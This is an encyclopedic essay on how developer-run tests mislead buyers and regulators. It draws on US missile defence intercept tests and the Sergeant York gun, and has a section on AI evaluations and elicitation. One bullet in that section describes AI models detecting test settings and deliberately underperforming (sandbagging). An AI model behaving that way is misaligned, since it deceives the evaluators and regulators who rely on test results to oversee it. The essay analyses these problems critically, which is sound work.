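# Rigged procurement tests and the integrity of AI capability and safety demonstrations

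## How tests inform a buyer or regulator, and how they can mislead

Buyers and regulators often rely on tests because they cannot try a product under the conditions that matter. An army cannot fire a missile interceptor at a real attack before buying it, and a building inspector cannot set fire to an occupied tower. The product's developer usually designs or runs at least some of the tests, and it has a financial interest in the result. A test is rigged if someone arranges or reports it so that the product looks better than it is. Disputes about such tests have involved weapons, building materials, aircraft, cars and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

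Buyers and regulators rely on developers for testing because developers have the equipment, the specialists and the earliest access. An outside body would have to pay for its own equipment and specialists. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes this reliance in the case of a sensor that Boeing built in the 1990s to guide an interceptor. The Pentagon's project office followed the work through one on-site engineer and a support contractor, and left Boeing to oversee its own subcontractor, TRW. Officials said they had "insight" into the work more than oversight of it. Two companies were competing for the contract, and the office had to avoid helping one more than the other.

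AI regulators are in much the same position. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The company assesses its own model and the regulator reads the assessment. Procurement specialists also use AI evaluation reports, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards institute. Yet Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that policymakers have limited information about how developers test for emerging risks.

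### What each party stands to gain

A seller wants to pass a test because a pass brings a contract or permission to sell. The programme office, the part of the buying organisation that manages the purchase, often wants a pass too, though it should want accurate results. GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) compared four US weapon programmes with five companies that had good records in product development. A weapon programme must win its funding again in every annual budget, and test results tended to become "scorecards" in that contest. Managers therefore had reasons to postpone difficult tests and to limit open discussion of results. They preferred to demonstrate enough progress to keep the programme going, rather than test against fixed criteria. Not having a valid test result could even help sponsors, because they could still assert projected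 performance.

DarkStar, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, is one of GAO's examples. The Pentagon allowed two years and $106 million to show that it was useful. After the first flight, testers raised concerns about the aircraft's stability, but managers overrode them to keep to the schedule. The aircraft crashed on its second flight. By the time the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1999, the cost had doubled to $212 million. GAO describes schedule pressure but reports no faked results.

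Testers have interests of their own. One programme manager told GAO that testers had insisted on checking a weapon against requirements the customer had already backed away from, because the regulations supported them. GAO calls a test that satisfies the rule but adds no knowledge "hollow testing", and noted that such a test can suit both the manager and the tester. Some testers also answer to the people whose products they test. GAO's *How Well Do The Military Services Perform Jointly In Combat?* (1984) found that the Pentagon office in charge of joint-service tests reported to the office that developed the weapons. Congress created a separate office to oversee operational testing in 1983, and GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) found that programme and service officials typically sought less testing than that office did.

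The companies in the 2000 study behaved differently. The manager of Boeing's 777-200 programme called test problems "gems to be mined", and DuPont counted a test as a failure only if it produced no useful information. GAO attributed this to incentives. A company committed to a whole development does not cancel it over one bad result, and it pays for any faults that reach its customers. Replacing original Pentium chips because of a flaw cost Intel about $500 million. But these firms were testing for their own information, and they might be less candid with an outside regulator who could deny approval over a bad result.

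### Demonstrations, tests and AI evaluations

A demonstration shows what a system can do under conditions its sponsor chooses. It can establish that something is possible, but it gives little idea of how often the system would work under other conditions.

A developmental test is meant to find and fix faults, and the developer runs it alone or with the customer. An operational test puts the system into realistic conditions, with typical users, to decide whether it is fit for use. Typical users matter because a weapon that works for the engineers who built it may not work for an ordinary crew. In US defence purchasing, contractors take part in developmental testing, while the government conducts the operational tests before full-rate production, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

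An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The model is the trained program that runs a product such as a chatbot. In the simplest kind of evaluation, evaluators give the model a set of questions, and a person, a program or a second model grades the answers. Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Evaluators may reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer, or connect it to tools such as a web browser through software called a scaffold.

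A score describes a model together with its test set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which elicitation changed results on certain tasks far more than the choice of model version did. Safety scores also vary with the set-up. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats.

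Elicitation also complicates the idea of an easy test, because AI developers do not always want a high score. A developer selling a coding assistant wants a high score on a coding test, but may prefer a low one on a test of whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, since a high score there can oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. Weak elicitation on the weapons test can make the model look safer than it is. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's own capability result as a lower bound, which someone with better tools or more computing power may exceed. The EU code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises under-elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

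Evaluators can also err in the other direction, by adjusting the set-up until it suits the particular questions in the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to tune on one set of questions and report results from another. The guidance calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Members of the network also agree that a report should describe the elicitation behind each result, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute.

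Outsiders see many of these results in a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) names OpenAI and Meta among the publishers of system cards and notes that Google publishes similar information in model cards and other documents. Developers choose what to include in these documents. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a standard format for reporting evaluations, argues that such reporting "is not a marketing exercise".

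### Seven ways a test can mislead

- An easier target: for early US missile intercept tests, the programme manager cut the decoys to a single large balloon, as GAO reported in 2002.
- Hidden help: in a Cold War interceptor programme, the Pentagon made a target more visible to the interceptor's infrared sensor and did not disclose it, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense*.
- A known script: the first four intercept tests of a later US system used the same trajectories, the same intercept point and the same time of day, and the defenders knew in advance what the objects would look like, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessment* (2001) pointed out.
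- Dropped data: the team that tested the Maverick air-to-surface missile in 1977 had no formal criteria for discarding flawed data, and it left out of its report that pilots were overloaded on fully cloudy days, GAO found.
- A special version of the product: a developer can score one version of a model and release another, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, would have evaluators state whether that happened.
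- A product that detects the test: AI models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over (evaluation awareness), and a model may also underperform on purpose (sandbagging).
- Vague words: contractors described a 1997 sensor flight as a "success" and the sensor's performance as "excellent" without defining either term, although they also reported that the sensor often detected targets where there were none, GAO found.

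In every one of these cases, the recorded score can be accurate. The interceptor may really have hit the target, and the model may really have answered the questions. But each case changes how much anyone can infer from the result about performance outside the test.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a buyer is considering a new system and 30% of systems like it work. An honest test passes 90% of the working systems and 20% of the failures. Somebody then makes the test easier, so that it passes 95% of the working systems and 80% of the failures. The results for 1,000 such systems, 300 of which work, are as follows.

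| | Honest test | Eased test |
|---|---|---|
| Working systems that pass (of 300) | 270 | 285 |
| Failures that pass (of 700) | 140 | 560 |
| All passes | 410 | 845 |
| Chance that a system works if it passed | 66% | 34% |
| Chance that a system works if it did not pass | 5% | 10% |

A pass on the honest test raises the buyer's confidence from 30% to 66% (270 divided by 410), but a pass on the eased test raises it only to 34% (285 divided by 845).

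How strongly a pass indicates a working system depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. A working system is 4.5 times as likely as a faulty one to pass the honest test (90% against 20%), but only about 1.2 times as likely to pass the eased one (95% against 80%). The fact that good systems pass an eased test doesn't justify it, because most faulty systems pass it too.

A buyer who knows that the test was eased can use the right column and avoid harm, but otherwise may use the left column and put the probability at 66% when the evidence supports 34%. Honest sellers are harmed too. If half of all systems take the honest test and half the eased one, and the buyer cannot tell which test a system took, a pass supports a probability of only about 44%, even if it was earned on the honest test.

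Selective reporting, which means publishing favourable runs and leaving out the rest, has a similar effect even when each run is honest. Suppose a seller runs the honest test three times and reports a pass if any run succeeds. If the runs are independent, about 49% of systems that should fail will pass, instead of 20%, and the chance that a reported pass is correct is about 47%. Real runs are rarely independent, so the exact figures would differ, but the buyer still needs to know how many runs there were.

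### Simple early tests, and four grades of case

The bottom row of the table shows that a system that fails even the eased test has only a 10% chance of working. Easy tests are worth holding because they let the developer learn this cheaply. They are good at exposing systems that don't work, but passing one is poor evidence that a system does work.

Another reason for engineers to start with simple tests is that a failure in a complicated test can be hard to trace. The companies in GAO's 2000 study first checked that components worked individually, then that they worked together in a controlled setting, and finally that the whole product worked in a realistic setting. The managers of THAAD, a US Army missile defence system, skipped much of the ground testing to meet an early fielding date and used flight tests to find out whether the design worked. Eight flights in a row failed. GAO traced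 several of the failures to problems that ground tests could have revealed.

The decision to fly only one balloon decoy looks reasonable in this light. According to GAO, an independent panel had advised that hitting a warhead in space was hard enough without decoys in the early tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the programme, accepted that such limits may be appropriate early on. It objected to supporters treating a successful intercept in July 2001 as a sign that the technology was ready to deploy.

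A simple test is legitimate when its sponsor describes it as simple and claims no more than it can support. Claims about the Maverick missile went beyond what its test could support. Four better-than-average pilots flew in mostly excellent weather over one small target area, with no friendly troops they might hit by mistake. The test team concluded that the missile had "impressive capabilities", and the Pentagon used the results to support its decision to develop the missile. GAO judged that the test had not established how the missile would perform across combat conditions.

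Whether a sponsor disclosed what it did, and how firmly anyone has established the facts, separates the cases into four grades.

Proven deception, the most serious category, requires a court, an official inquiry or an admission to have established that somebody meant to mislead. It is fair to call a test "rigged" only with that kind of support. Undisclosed help means that records show an advantage the sponsor kept from the people relying on the result, whatever the motive. The Cold War target with enhanced infrared visibility is an example. Disclosed simplification covers tests that the sponsor made easier and described as such. These tests may provide very little evidence, but they don't deceive anyone.

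The last grade, disputed allegation, applies when someone has made a specific accusation and no inquiry has settled it. A former TRW engineer alleged, in a lawsuit she filed in 1996 and later widened, that the company had misled the Pentagon about software for telling warheads from decoys. The Justice Department investigated until 1999 and declined to join the suit. A team of scientists reviewed the software for the Pentagon and reported that it was well designed and worked properly, despite some weaknesses. But the team used data that Boeing and TRW supplied and did not process the unfiltered, unsummarised test records itself. GAO concluded that the review had neither definitively proved nor disproved TRW's claim.

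## US missile intercept tests since 1984

Hit-to-kill interceptors carry no explosive and destroy an incoming warhead by colliding with it, usually above the atmosphere. They have to steer into a small object at a closing speed of several kilometres per second. They also have to distinguish the warhead from any decoys the attacker releases with it, a task engineers call "discrimination". US flight tests have produced much better evidence about hitting than about discrimination, and several disputes over the tests began with claims that did not separate the two.

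### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The US Army made the first hit-to-kill intercept in ballistic missile defence on 10 June 1984, on the fourth and last flight of the Homing Overlay Experiment. None of the first three flights had ended in an intercept. The interceptor, launched from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, hit a mock warhead carried by a missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. An infrared sensor steered the kill vehicle, the part that hits the target, and just before impact the vehicle opened a net of spokes 13 feet across. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article by the historical office of the Army's missile defence command, puts the combined speed at more than four miles per second.

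Ten years later, GAO reported that the Pentagon had also planned to deceive the Soviet Union by making a miss look like a hit if the interceptor narrowly missed. The Pentagon hoped to influence the Soviet view of American missile defences during arms control talks. The plan was in place for the first two flights, in 1983, but did not affect either result. The Pentagon dropped it before the third flight.

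The Pentagon never told Congress about the plan, although a false report of a hit would have misled Congress as well as Moscow. Some members later worried that a misleading test had helped justify the $30 billion spent on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" programme. GAO found no evidence that the Pentagon deceived Congress when it reported the fourth flight as a success. The data were consistent with a real collision, and the collision, not an explosive charge, destroyed the target.

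The New York Times had suggested that the result was faked another way, with a radar beacon on the target guiding the interceptor to it. The Army's historical office answered in The Eagle, quoting GAO's investigators. The target did carry a beacon, but it was there so that ground crews could track the target for safety. The interceptor had no receiver for the signal, and a beacon of that type could not have provided final guidance anyway. This convincingly answers the beacon allegation, but the article doesn't mention the deception plan or that the target had been made more visible in infrared.

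GAO considered enhancing the target reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would perform, but the Pentagon did not report the enhancement to Congress. The fourth flight was good evidence that the interceptor could hit a target it had found but, because the target had been enhanced, weaker evidence that the sensor could find an ordinary warhead.

The deception plan counts as a proven attempt to deceive, though it never produced a false result. The enhanced target gave the interceptor undisclosed help. GAO examined and rejected the allegation that the fourth intercept was fake.

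### The sensor test of June 1997

In the 1990s Boeing and Raytheon were competing to build the kill vehicle for a new national missile defense system. Before the system's first intercept attempt, each company's sensor flew past a group of targets and recorded them. Boeing's sensor flew on 24 June 1997, in Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), and observed a mock warhead, three decoys shaped like a warhead and five balloons.

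The sensor measured the infrared radiation from each object and sent the measurements to the ground, where Boeing processed them. Software from TRW, Boeing's subcontractor, then extracted features from each object's signal. It compared these features with reference data, which are predictions of how each object should look at each moment of the flight, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

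Programme officials told GAO that they regarded the flight as an early experiment to reduce risk in later tests. They had not originally planned to test the discrimination software and added that task just before the flight. The tools for processing the data were not yet available, and a Boeing engineer had to track the objects by hand.

A blockage in the flow of coolant gas left the sensor's detectors 20 to 30% warmer than intended, by Boeing's account, and warm detectors produce noisy signals. The power supply added more electrical noise, which the sensor often registered as objects that were not there. Its false alarm rate was more than 200 times the limit Boeing had set. Before the launch, Boeing and TRW knew about the cooling and power supply problems, and Boeing had decided not to judge the sensor by most of its requirements.

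Experts whom GAO hired from Utah State University concluded that the extra warmth shortened the sensor's detection range by only about 7%, and that the power supply caused most of the false alarms. But they did not assess discrimination, which depends on measuring each object's brightness accurately. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, had found large errors in the sensor's measurements.

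Boeing and TRW nevertheless reported that the software had picked out the mock warhead. TRW based this result on about one third of the target signals. Brendan Godfrey's report for the Pentagon, *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (2007), gives the period analysed as 17 seconds. Boeing had reported collecting signals for about 54 seconds.

TRW had a plausible reason to leave out the early signals. The sensor's temperature was still fluctuating, and the interruptions would have made the software drop its tracks and start again. TRW's exclusion of the last seconds is harder to explain. The former TRW engineer who sued the company alleged that it left them out because the software was choosing a decoy by then. The team that reviewed the software for the Pentagon said that objects had begun to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that TRW had stopped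 using the data several seconds before that happened. Boeing said the last seconds were excluded because the images had started to blur as the sensor flew past.

TRW later analysed a few more seconds of data, in which one decoy rose in the ranking but the mock warhead stayed first. GAO could not determine whether the remaining excluded data were usable or would have put a decoy first. Analysts working for Godfrey found about seven more usable seconds after the original 17, and the warhead stayed first throughout. Some critics believe that 11 more were usable and would have led the software to choose a decoy.

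TRW also trimmed the reference data to the same period, because the software compares a signal with the prediction for the same moment. The contractors had also adjusted the predictions after the flight, using the actual cloud cover and the sensor's recorded temperatures. Godfrey considered this reasonable in an experiment, provided the contractors disclosed it. Still, the flight is poor evidence that the predictions would work on another flight, because its data helped to shape them.

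### What the contractors disclosed, and when

The limitations reached the Pentagon in writing over several months. The table follows GAO's reconstruction.

| Date | Document | What Boeing and TRW wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 1997 | Briefing charts | The sensor detected the targets, and the software distinguished the warhead from the decoys |
| 22 August 1997 | Full test report | The sensor's performance was "excellent", but it had a cooling fault, a noisy power supply and many false alarms |
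| 11 December 1997 | Briefing charts | The sensor had a low probability of detection and inconsistent calibration, and one object rose in the ranking near the end |
| 1 April 1998 | Revised addendum | The discrimination result used about a third of the signals and trimmed reference data, and software for filling gaps in the signals had not worked as designed |

The Pentagon therefore had a written claim of successful discrimination about seven and a half months before it had a written account of the data behind it. The April addendum was also a response to questions from the project office, its support contractor Nichols Research, and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, which was already investigating an allegation of fraud. Project officials and Nichols staff told GAO that the contractors had explained everything orally in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a document to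 confirm it.

Boeing described the sensor's problems in the body of the August 22 report, but in the summary it confirmed the "excellent" performance of all the sensor's subsystems. When GAO asked about the word, Boeing replied that the sensor had produced useful data despite the heat, and that it knew of no other sensor that could have done so. "Excellent" may fairly describe how well the sensor worked given its faults, but someone who read only the summary would probably have concluded that it had no serious ones.

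The project office also did not pass the oral disclosures on to the rest of the Pentagon, because it considered itself the office responsible for the contract. It thought the problems were normal for an early test and easy to correct.

Senior officials meanwhile made strong claims to Congress. Theodore Postol collected several of them in *A Summary of Technical Findings that Result from the Cooling System Failure* (2002). Lieutenant General Lester Lyles, who ran the Pentagon's missile defence organisation, testified on 22 April 1998, three weeks after the addendum, that the Boeing and Raytheon sensor flights "allow us to discriminate and determine what is an actual target". His successor, Ronald Kadish, told Congress in 2000 that the flights had demonstrated "a robustness in discrimination capability". Godfrey later concluded that such claims seemed "overly broad" and that the IFT-1A data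 did not fully support them.

### The lawsuit and the investigations

The former TRW engineer, Nira Schwartz, joined the company in September 1995 and helped evaluate a mathematical filter that TRW planned to add to its discrimination software. In February 1996 she reported that the filter could not extract the features it needed, and she demanded that TRW tell Boeing's predecessor and the Pentagon. TRW fired her the next month. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share any money recovered. She later extended the case to IFT-1A. TRW removed the filter from its software in October 1996, saying that the filter needed more computing power than the kill vehicle had.

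Two technical reviews influenced the Justice Department's decision not to join her lawsuit. Nichols Research tested TRW's software on simulated targets and found that it met Boeing's requirements in nearly all cases. But according to GAO, Nichols gave the software perfect knowledge of what the warhead and decoys would look like and used no data from the flight.

A criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, because the company already worked for the project office. The missile defence programme then turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, an advisory group from federally funded research centres. The five reviewers came from Lincoln Laboratory, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Aerospace Corporation. They checked the logic of TRW's software by writing their own versions of its main parts. But they ran these versions on the same third of the signals, which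 Boeing and TRW had already processed, and built their reference data from 200 of TRW's own 1,000 simulations. Any error or biased selection in the contractors' data would therefore have carried over into the review.

A member of the team told GAO that this was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data. The team did call the software fragile in its report, because its performance could degrade significantly if the targets did not look as predicted.

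The investigators had a problem with independence too. Godfrey found that they had relied mainly on Schwartz for technical advice, though she had a financial and personal interest in the outcome. The court dismissed Schwartz's case in 2003, partly because the Pentagon had invoked state secrets and refused to provide classified documents. The dismissal did not settle whether her technical allegations were true.

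Postol, a professor at MIT, wrote to the White House in May 2000, charging that the contractors and the programme office had tampered with the data to hide that simple decoys could defeat the system. The FBI concluded in 2001 that the claim of altered data was unfounded and that the rest was a scientific dispute with no basis for a criminal case. Postol responded that the FBI had not really investigated.

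By 2002 he was arguing that the overheated sensor had collected no usable data at all. His case depends on how steeply a detector's thermal noise rises with its temperature. In Postol's estimate, the noise grows by a factor of

√[(T/T₀)^(3/2) × e^((E/k)(T − T₀)/(T·T₀))]

where T₀ is the design temperature, T is the actual temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy that frees an electron in this type of detector (0.054 electronvolts). Postol took 12 kelvin as the design temperature and 14 to 15 kelvin as the actual one, and put the increase in noise at 100 to 200 times. He concluded that the range at which the sensor could first detect targets had fallen from 460 kilometres to 90 or less.

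Godfrey had access to the classified records, and his temperatures were lower. He reported that the detectors were 1.2 to 1.5 kelvin too warm during the last 25 to 30 seconds of data collection. With those figures and the same 12-kelvin starting point, Postol's formula gives a roughly 12- to 20-fold increase in noise, which is still large but far below Postol's headline estimate. Godfrey also judged that ground calibration was accurate to within about 10%, good enough for a meaningful comparison with the predictions. Postol disagreed, because a calibration error could make one object look like another.

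One of Postol's charges turned out to be wrong. He had alleged that someone removed a half-inflated balloon from the data because it looked too much like the warhead, but Godfrey found all the medium balloons in the data. The missing object was a small, faint decoy that the contractors had struggled to track, and they included it in their revised report.

GAO concluded in February 2002 that Boeing and TRW had disclosed the key results and limitations to the project office. It would not vouch for TRW's claim that the software had picked out the warhead. GAO said nobody had independently verified that claim, and it lacked the engineers and computers to rerun the analysis itself.

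Subrata Ghoshroy, the technical adviser on GAO's review, disagreed with its conclusions. According to Godfrey, he accused GAO in late 2005 of suppressing evidence that the contractor had made false statements and manipulated data. He also saw a conflict of interest in the outside review, because he believed TRW's software drew on ideas from Lincoln Laboratory, which had supplied two of the reviewers. GAO's management strongly denied the accusations and offered other explanations for his concerns.

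One of Ghoshroy's concerns was the range at which the sensor had first detected the targets. The contractors initially reported it as 107% of the specified range, but in their revised report they gave it as about two thirds of the "nominal" range. Boeing told GAO that the nominal range was much longer than the specified one, so both statements could be true. Neither company could document the nominal range.

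The last inquiry concerned the reviewers. An MIT professor who examined the complaints about the two Lincoln Laboratory scientists recommended a full investigation in 2002, but the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency refused access to the classified documents. The Pentagon eventually appointed Godfrey, a physicist who directed the Air Force's research office. He and an adviser interviewed 49 people. Godfrey found no research misconduct, but he criticised the team for leaving the sensor's faults out of its report and called its overall verdict on the software "overly generous". His remit did not cover alleged misconduct by Boeing and TRW.

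The allegation of fraud in IFT-1A therefore remains disputed. No court or inquiry has found that anyone meant to deceive, and the bodies that considered the question either rejected the charge or did not test the underlying claim. The official record does support the narrower criticism that the contractors and senior officials claimed more for the flight than its data could justify.

### Balloons in the intercept tests

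Boeing's sensor never flew in an intercept test. Boeing became manager of the whole system in 1998 and chose Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own. By the time the intercept tests began in October 1999, the programme had cut the planned eight decoys to one large balloon.

Larry Welch, the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a defence research organisation, led the independent panel behind this decision. The panel found in its February 1998 report that US programmes had not yet shown they could reliably hit even a simple target. Kadish later testified that the panel had wanted no decoys in the first tests, and that his organisation kept one so that the tests would involve some discrimination.

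People inside the programme disagreed about removing decoys. GAO found that Raytheon wanted to keep the full set, partly because removing any would mean changing its software, and was confident that it could still hit the warhead. One senior official also objected because she wanted a more complete test. Boeing and TRW had recommended three balloons. They pointed out that some decoys had not deployed properly in 1997, which could leave the kill vehicle facing objects it had no predictions for. Another official argued that the countries likely to attack could build only simple missiles.

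The 2.2-metre balloon was easy to tell from the warhead because it looked about six times as bright to the kill vehicle's infrared sensor (Wright and Gronlund, 2002, *Decoys and Discrimination in Intercept Test IFT-8*, Union of Concerned Scientists). The programme later switched to a 1.7-metre balloon. If its surface was similar, this balloon would have looked about 3.6 times as bright as the warhead, because brightness is proportional to area (6 × 1.7² ÷ 2.2²).

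The kill vehicle has to select its target by the brightness and flicker of each object, because every object appears as a point of light until a second or two before impact. By the time shapes are visible, it is too late to act on them. A kill vehicle that can accelerate sideways at four times the force of gravity moves only about 20 metres in one second (½ × 39 × 1²), while decoys may be hundreds of metres from the warhead.

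The defenders' advance information about the objects could be wrong if a decoy malfunctioned. In the July 2000 test, the decoy balloon failed to inflate properly. Kadish, who was on camera when he heard, said, "It presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect." The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so the test did not show how serious the problem was.

The medium-sized balloons from 1997 would have made later tests harder, but a Pentagon plan from May 2000 included them in none of those tests. Wright and Gronlund estimated that the balloons were about as bright as the warhead, and suggested that this may be why they were left out. An innocent explanation is that one of the balloons had only partly inflated in 1997. Both explanations fit the evidence, and in either case leaving the balloons out made the tests easier for the kill vehicle.

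The next table summarises the 18 intercept attempts from 1999 to 2018, based on *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019).

| Tests | Decoys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | One balloon, about six times as bright as the warhead | Hit |
| January and July 2000 | The same type of balloon | Both failed |
| July and December 2001 | One smaller balloon, probably more than three times as bright | Both hit |
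| March and October 2002 | One large balloon and two small, dim ones | Both hit |
| December 2002 to February 2005 (three tests) | Never reached the final engagement | All failed |
| 2006 and 2007 | None | A glancing blow, then a hit |
| 2008 | Decoys failed to deploy | Hit |
| 2010 to 2013 (three tests) | Planned | All failed |
| June 2014 | Apparently two | Hit |
| May 2017 | Apparently one, dimmer than the warhead | Hit |

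Nine of the 18 attempts destroyed the target, and the Missile Defense Agency also counts the glancing blow as a success. Seven of those nine tests included decoys. In the five up to 2002, the decoys clearly differed from the warhead in brightness, and more limited information suggests the same for those in 2014 and 2017. These results are good evidence that the kill vehicle can hit a warhead it can recognise, but very weak evidence about whether it can tell a warhead from a similar-looking decoy, because a system with poor discrimination could have hit the target in all seven tests.

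Wright identified other simplifications. The warhead in the 2017 test spun steadily, so its signal did not fluctuate. Early plans called for tests against a tumbling warhead in 2001 and 2002, but none had taken place by the end of 2018. In the July 2001 test, the objects seem to have been lined up along the kill vehicle's direction of approach, which kept them all in its narrow field of view. Wright inferred this from images and a Pentagon briefing and had no comparable data for the other tests.

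The single balloon was a disclosed simplification, which Kadish explained to Congress.

### Beacons on the targets

The hit on 14 July 2001 led to another accusation of rigging. The Pentagon confirmed to the trade magazine Defense Week that the target had carried a satellite-positioning (GPS) beacon. *The rigged missile defense test*, an opinion piece published in Salon that month, said the beacon had "guided the kill vehicle toward it". Kadish acknowledged that the three earlier tests had also used a beacon, and a Pentagon official conceded to Reuters that real warheads would not carry one.

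Wright and Gronlund cite a trade-press article from December 1999 which reported that the mock warhead would carry a GPS device. Specialists could have known about the beacon from then on, but much of the public learned about it only after the celebrations in July 2001.

A beacon's position signal can help a range crew track a target and help the defence decide where to send the interceptor. Steering the kill vehicle in its final seconds is a different task, for which it relies on its infrared sensor. GAO had settled a similar question about guidance in the 1984 test by checking whether the interceptor carried a receiver. Salon offered no such evidence that the beacon guided the kill vehicle, so that claim is disputed, although the beacon's presence is established. Even a beacon that only helped with planning would make a test easier than a real attack.

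### Intercept testing up to 2026

Official descriptions of the later tests have sometimes suggested more than the tests could show. After the 2014 intercept, the U.S. Air Force's *US conducts successful missile intercept test in Pacific* reported that the kill vehicle had "performed discrimination". The statement may be accurate, but Wright pointed out that the Missile Defense Agency's own report to Congress rated the task's difficulty near the minimum. The Pentagon's independent test office found that none of the tests from 2010 to 2014 had included complex countermeasures. The 2017 test was supposed to involve a "very realistic" combat scenario, but experts said it did not replicate combat conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times.

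In December 2023 an interceptor from Vandenberg hit an intermediate-range target that a cargo aircraft had released over the Pacific. The interceptor can use either two or three of its rocket stages, and this test was new in releasing the kill vehicle after the second, which allows an intercept closer to the launch site. Janes reported that in the previous test, in 2021, the rocket had carried only a mock-up of the kill vehicle. The 2023 hit was useful evidence about the rocket and the guidance, but such a hit does not show whether the interceptor can tell a warhead from decoys unless the target comes with decoys that are hard to recognise.

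A replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, is still in development. Motor problems delayed it by 18 months, and by August 2026 it had passed two important tests ahead of its design review, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026). That month Lockheed Martin and L3Harris announced a successful test of its second-stage motor, as reported in *L3Harris, Lockheed Conduct NGI Rocket Motor Test Fire* (Aviation Week, 2026). A new target missile for future tests of the interceptor has made its first flight, according to *New Target Vehicle for Missile Defense Tests Makes First Flight* (Air & Space Forces Magazine).

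The interceptor is to be part of Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the whole United States. The first large Golden Dome tests focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (Easley, 2026).

None of this work adds public evidence that a US homeland interceptor can pick out a warhead from decoys made to look like it. This lack of evidence does not prove the system would fail, since some capabilities are classified and an attacker's decoys might also malfunction. To produce such evidence, the Pentagon would have to fly decoys as bright as the warhead, let the warhead tumble, and give the defenders no exact description of either in advance.

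## The Sergeant York gun and the Pentagon's independent test office

The Sergeant York was an anti-aircraft gun that the US Army began developing in 1977 to protect tanks and troops near the front line. It had two 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis and used a radar to find aircraft and a computer to aim at them. The programme was also called DIVAD, short for "division air defense". The Army planned to buy 614 guns for about $4 billion, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the Army had received 64.

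The Sergeant York gun is best remembered for an accusation that the Army rigged a test in 1984. Official records more strongly support the criticism that the Army ordered the gun before testing it realistically and gave Congress an incomplete account of its tests.

### The "hands-off" strategy

The Army wanted the gun in service within about six and a half years. Seven other major Army weapons had taken nearly 12 years on average, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986). To save time, the Army planned to start production before development was finished, a practice called concurrency. It also left the two competing companies, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, largely alone for the 29 months they spent building prototypes, holding a two-day design review at each company every quarter and otherwise relying on the companies' own reports. The companies had to meet 12 firm requirements but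 could trade away any of 43 others to lower the cost, and Ford left out night vision.

The Army knew this was risky and took some precautions. Both companies had to use proven parts, and Ford's design combined an existing tank chassis, Swedish guns and a radar from the F-16 fighter. Ford also gave an unusually broad warranty that required it to correct design faults without raising the price. But the warranty only covered the specifications in the contract, which the Army would check in controlled developmental tests. If the gun met those specifications but failed to protect troops in a realistic battle, the warranty did not require Ford to fix it.

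The contract also made it costly to wait for test results. Ford had agreed to fixed prices for three yearly batches of guns, and the Army had to order each batch by a set date, whatever the tests had shown by then. GAO credited the fixed prices with keeping costs stable, but concluded that officials gave them too much weight when deciding whether to go ahead.

Concurrency can work. The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System under a similar strategy and had it in service in just over six years. The rocket system was simpler because it didn't have to track moving targets. Its schedule also included operational tests of production units before full-scale production, while the original Sergeant York schedule put those tests afterwards.

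### The contest with General Dynamics

The two companies' prototypes competed in a "shoot-off" at Fort Bliss, Texas, from June to November 1980. By most accounts, General Dynamics' gun hit 19 targets and Ford's hit nine, according to a case study in the Army's journal for military lawyers (Department of the Army, 1988). Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) adds that Ford's gun hit only helicopters and never a drone aircraft, although the drones flew in straight lines. The Army chose Ford in May 1981.

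The dispute is partly about scoring. Both companies fired some shells with proximity fuses, which detonate a shell when it gets near a target. According to the case study, an Army laboratory counted every explosion of Ford's proximity shells as a certain kill but disqualified General Dynamics' because they used a non-regulation fuse. Counting near misses is reasonable, since an explosion close to an aircraft can destroy it, but it is harder to justify counting all of them as kills for Ford and none for General Dynamics.

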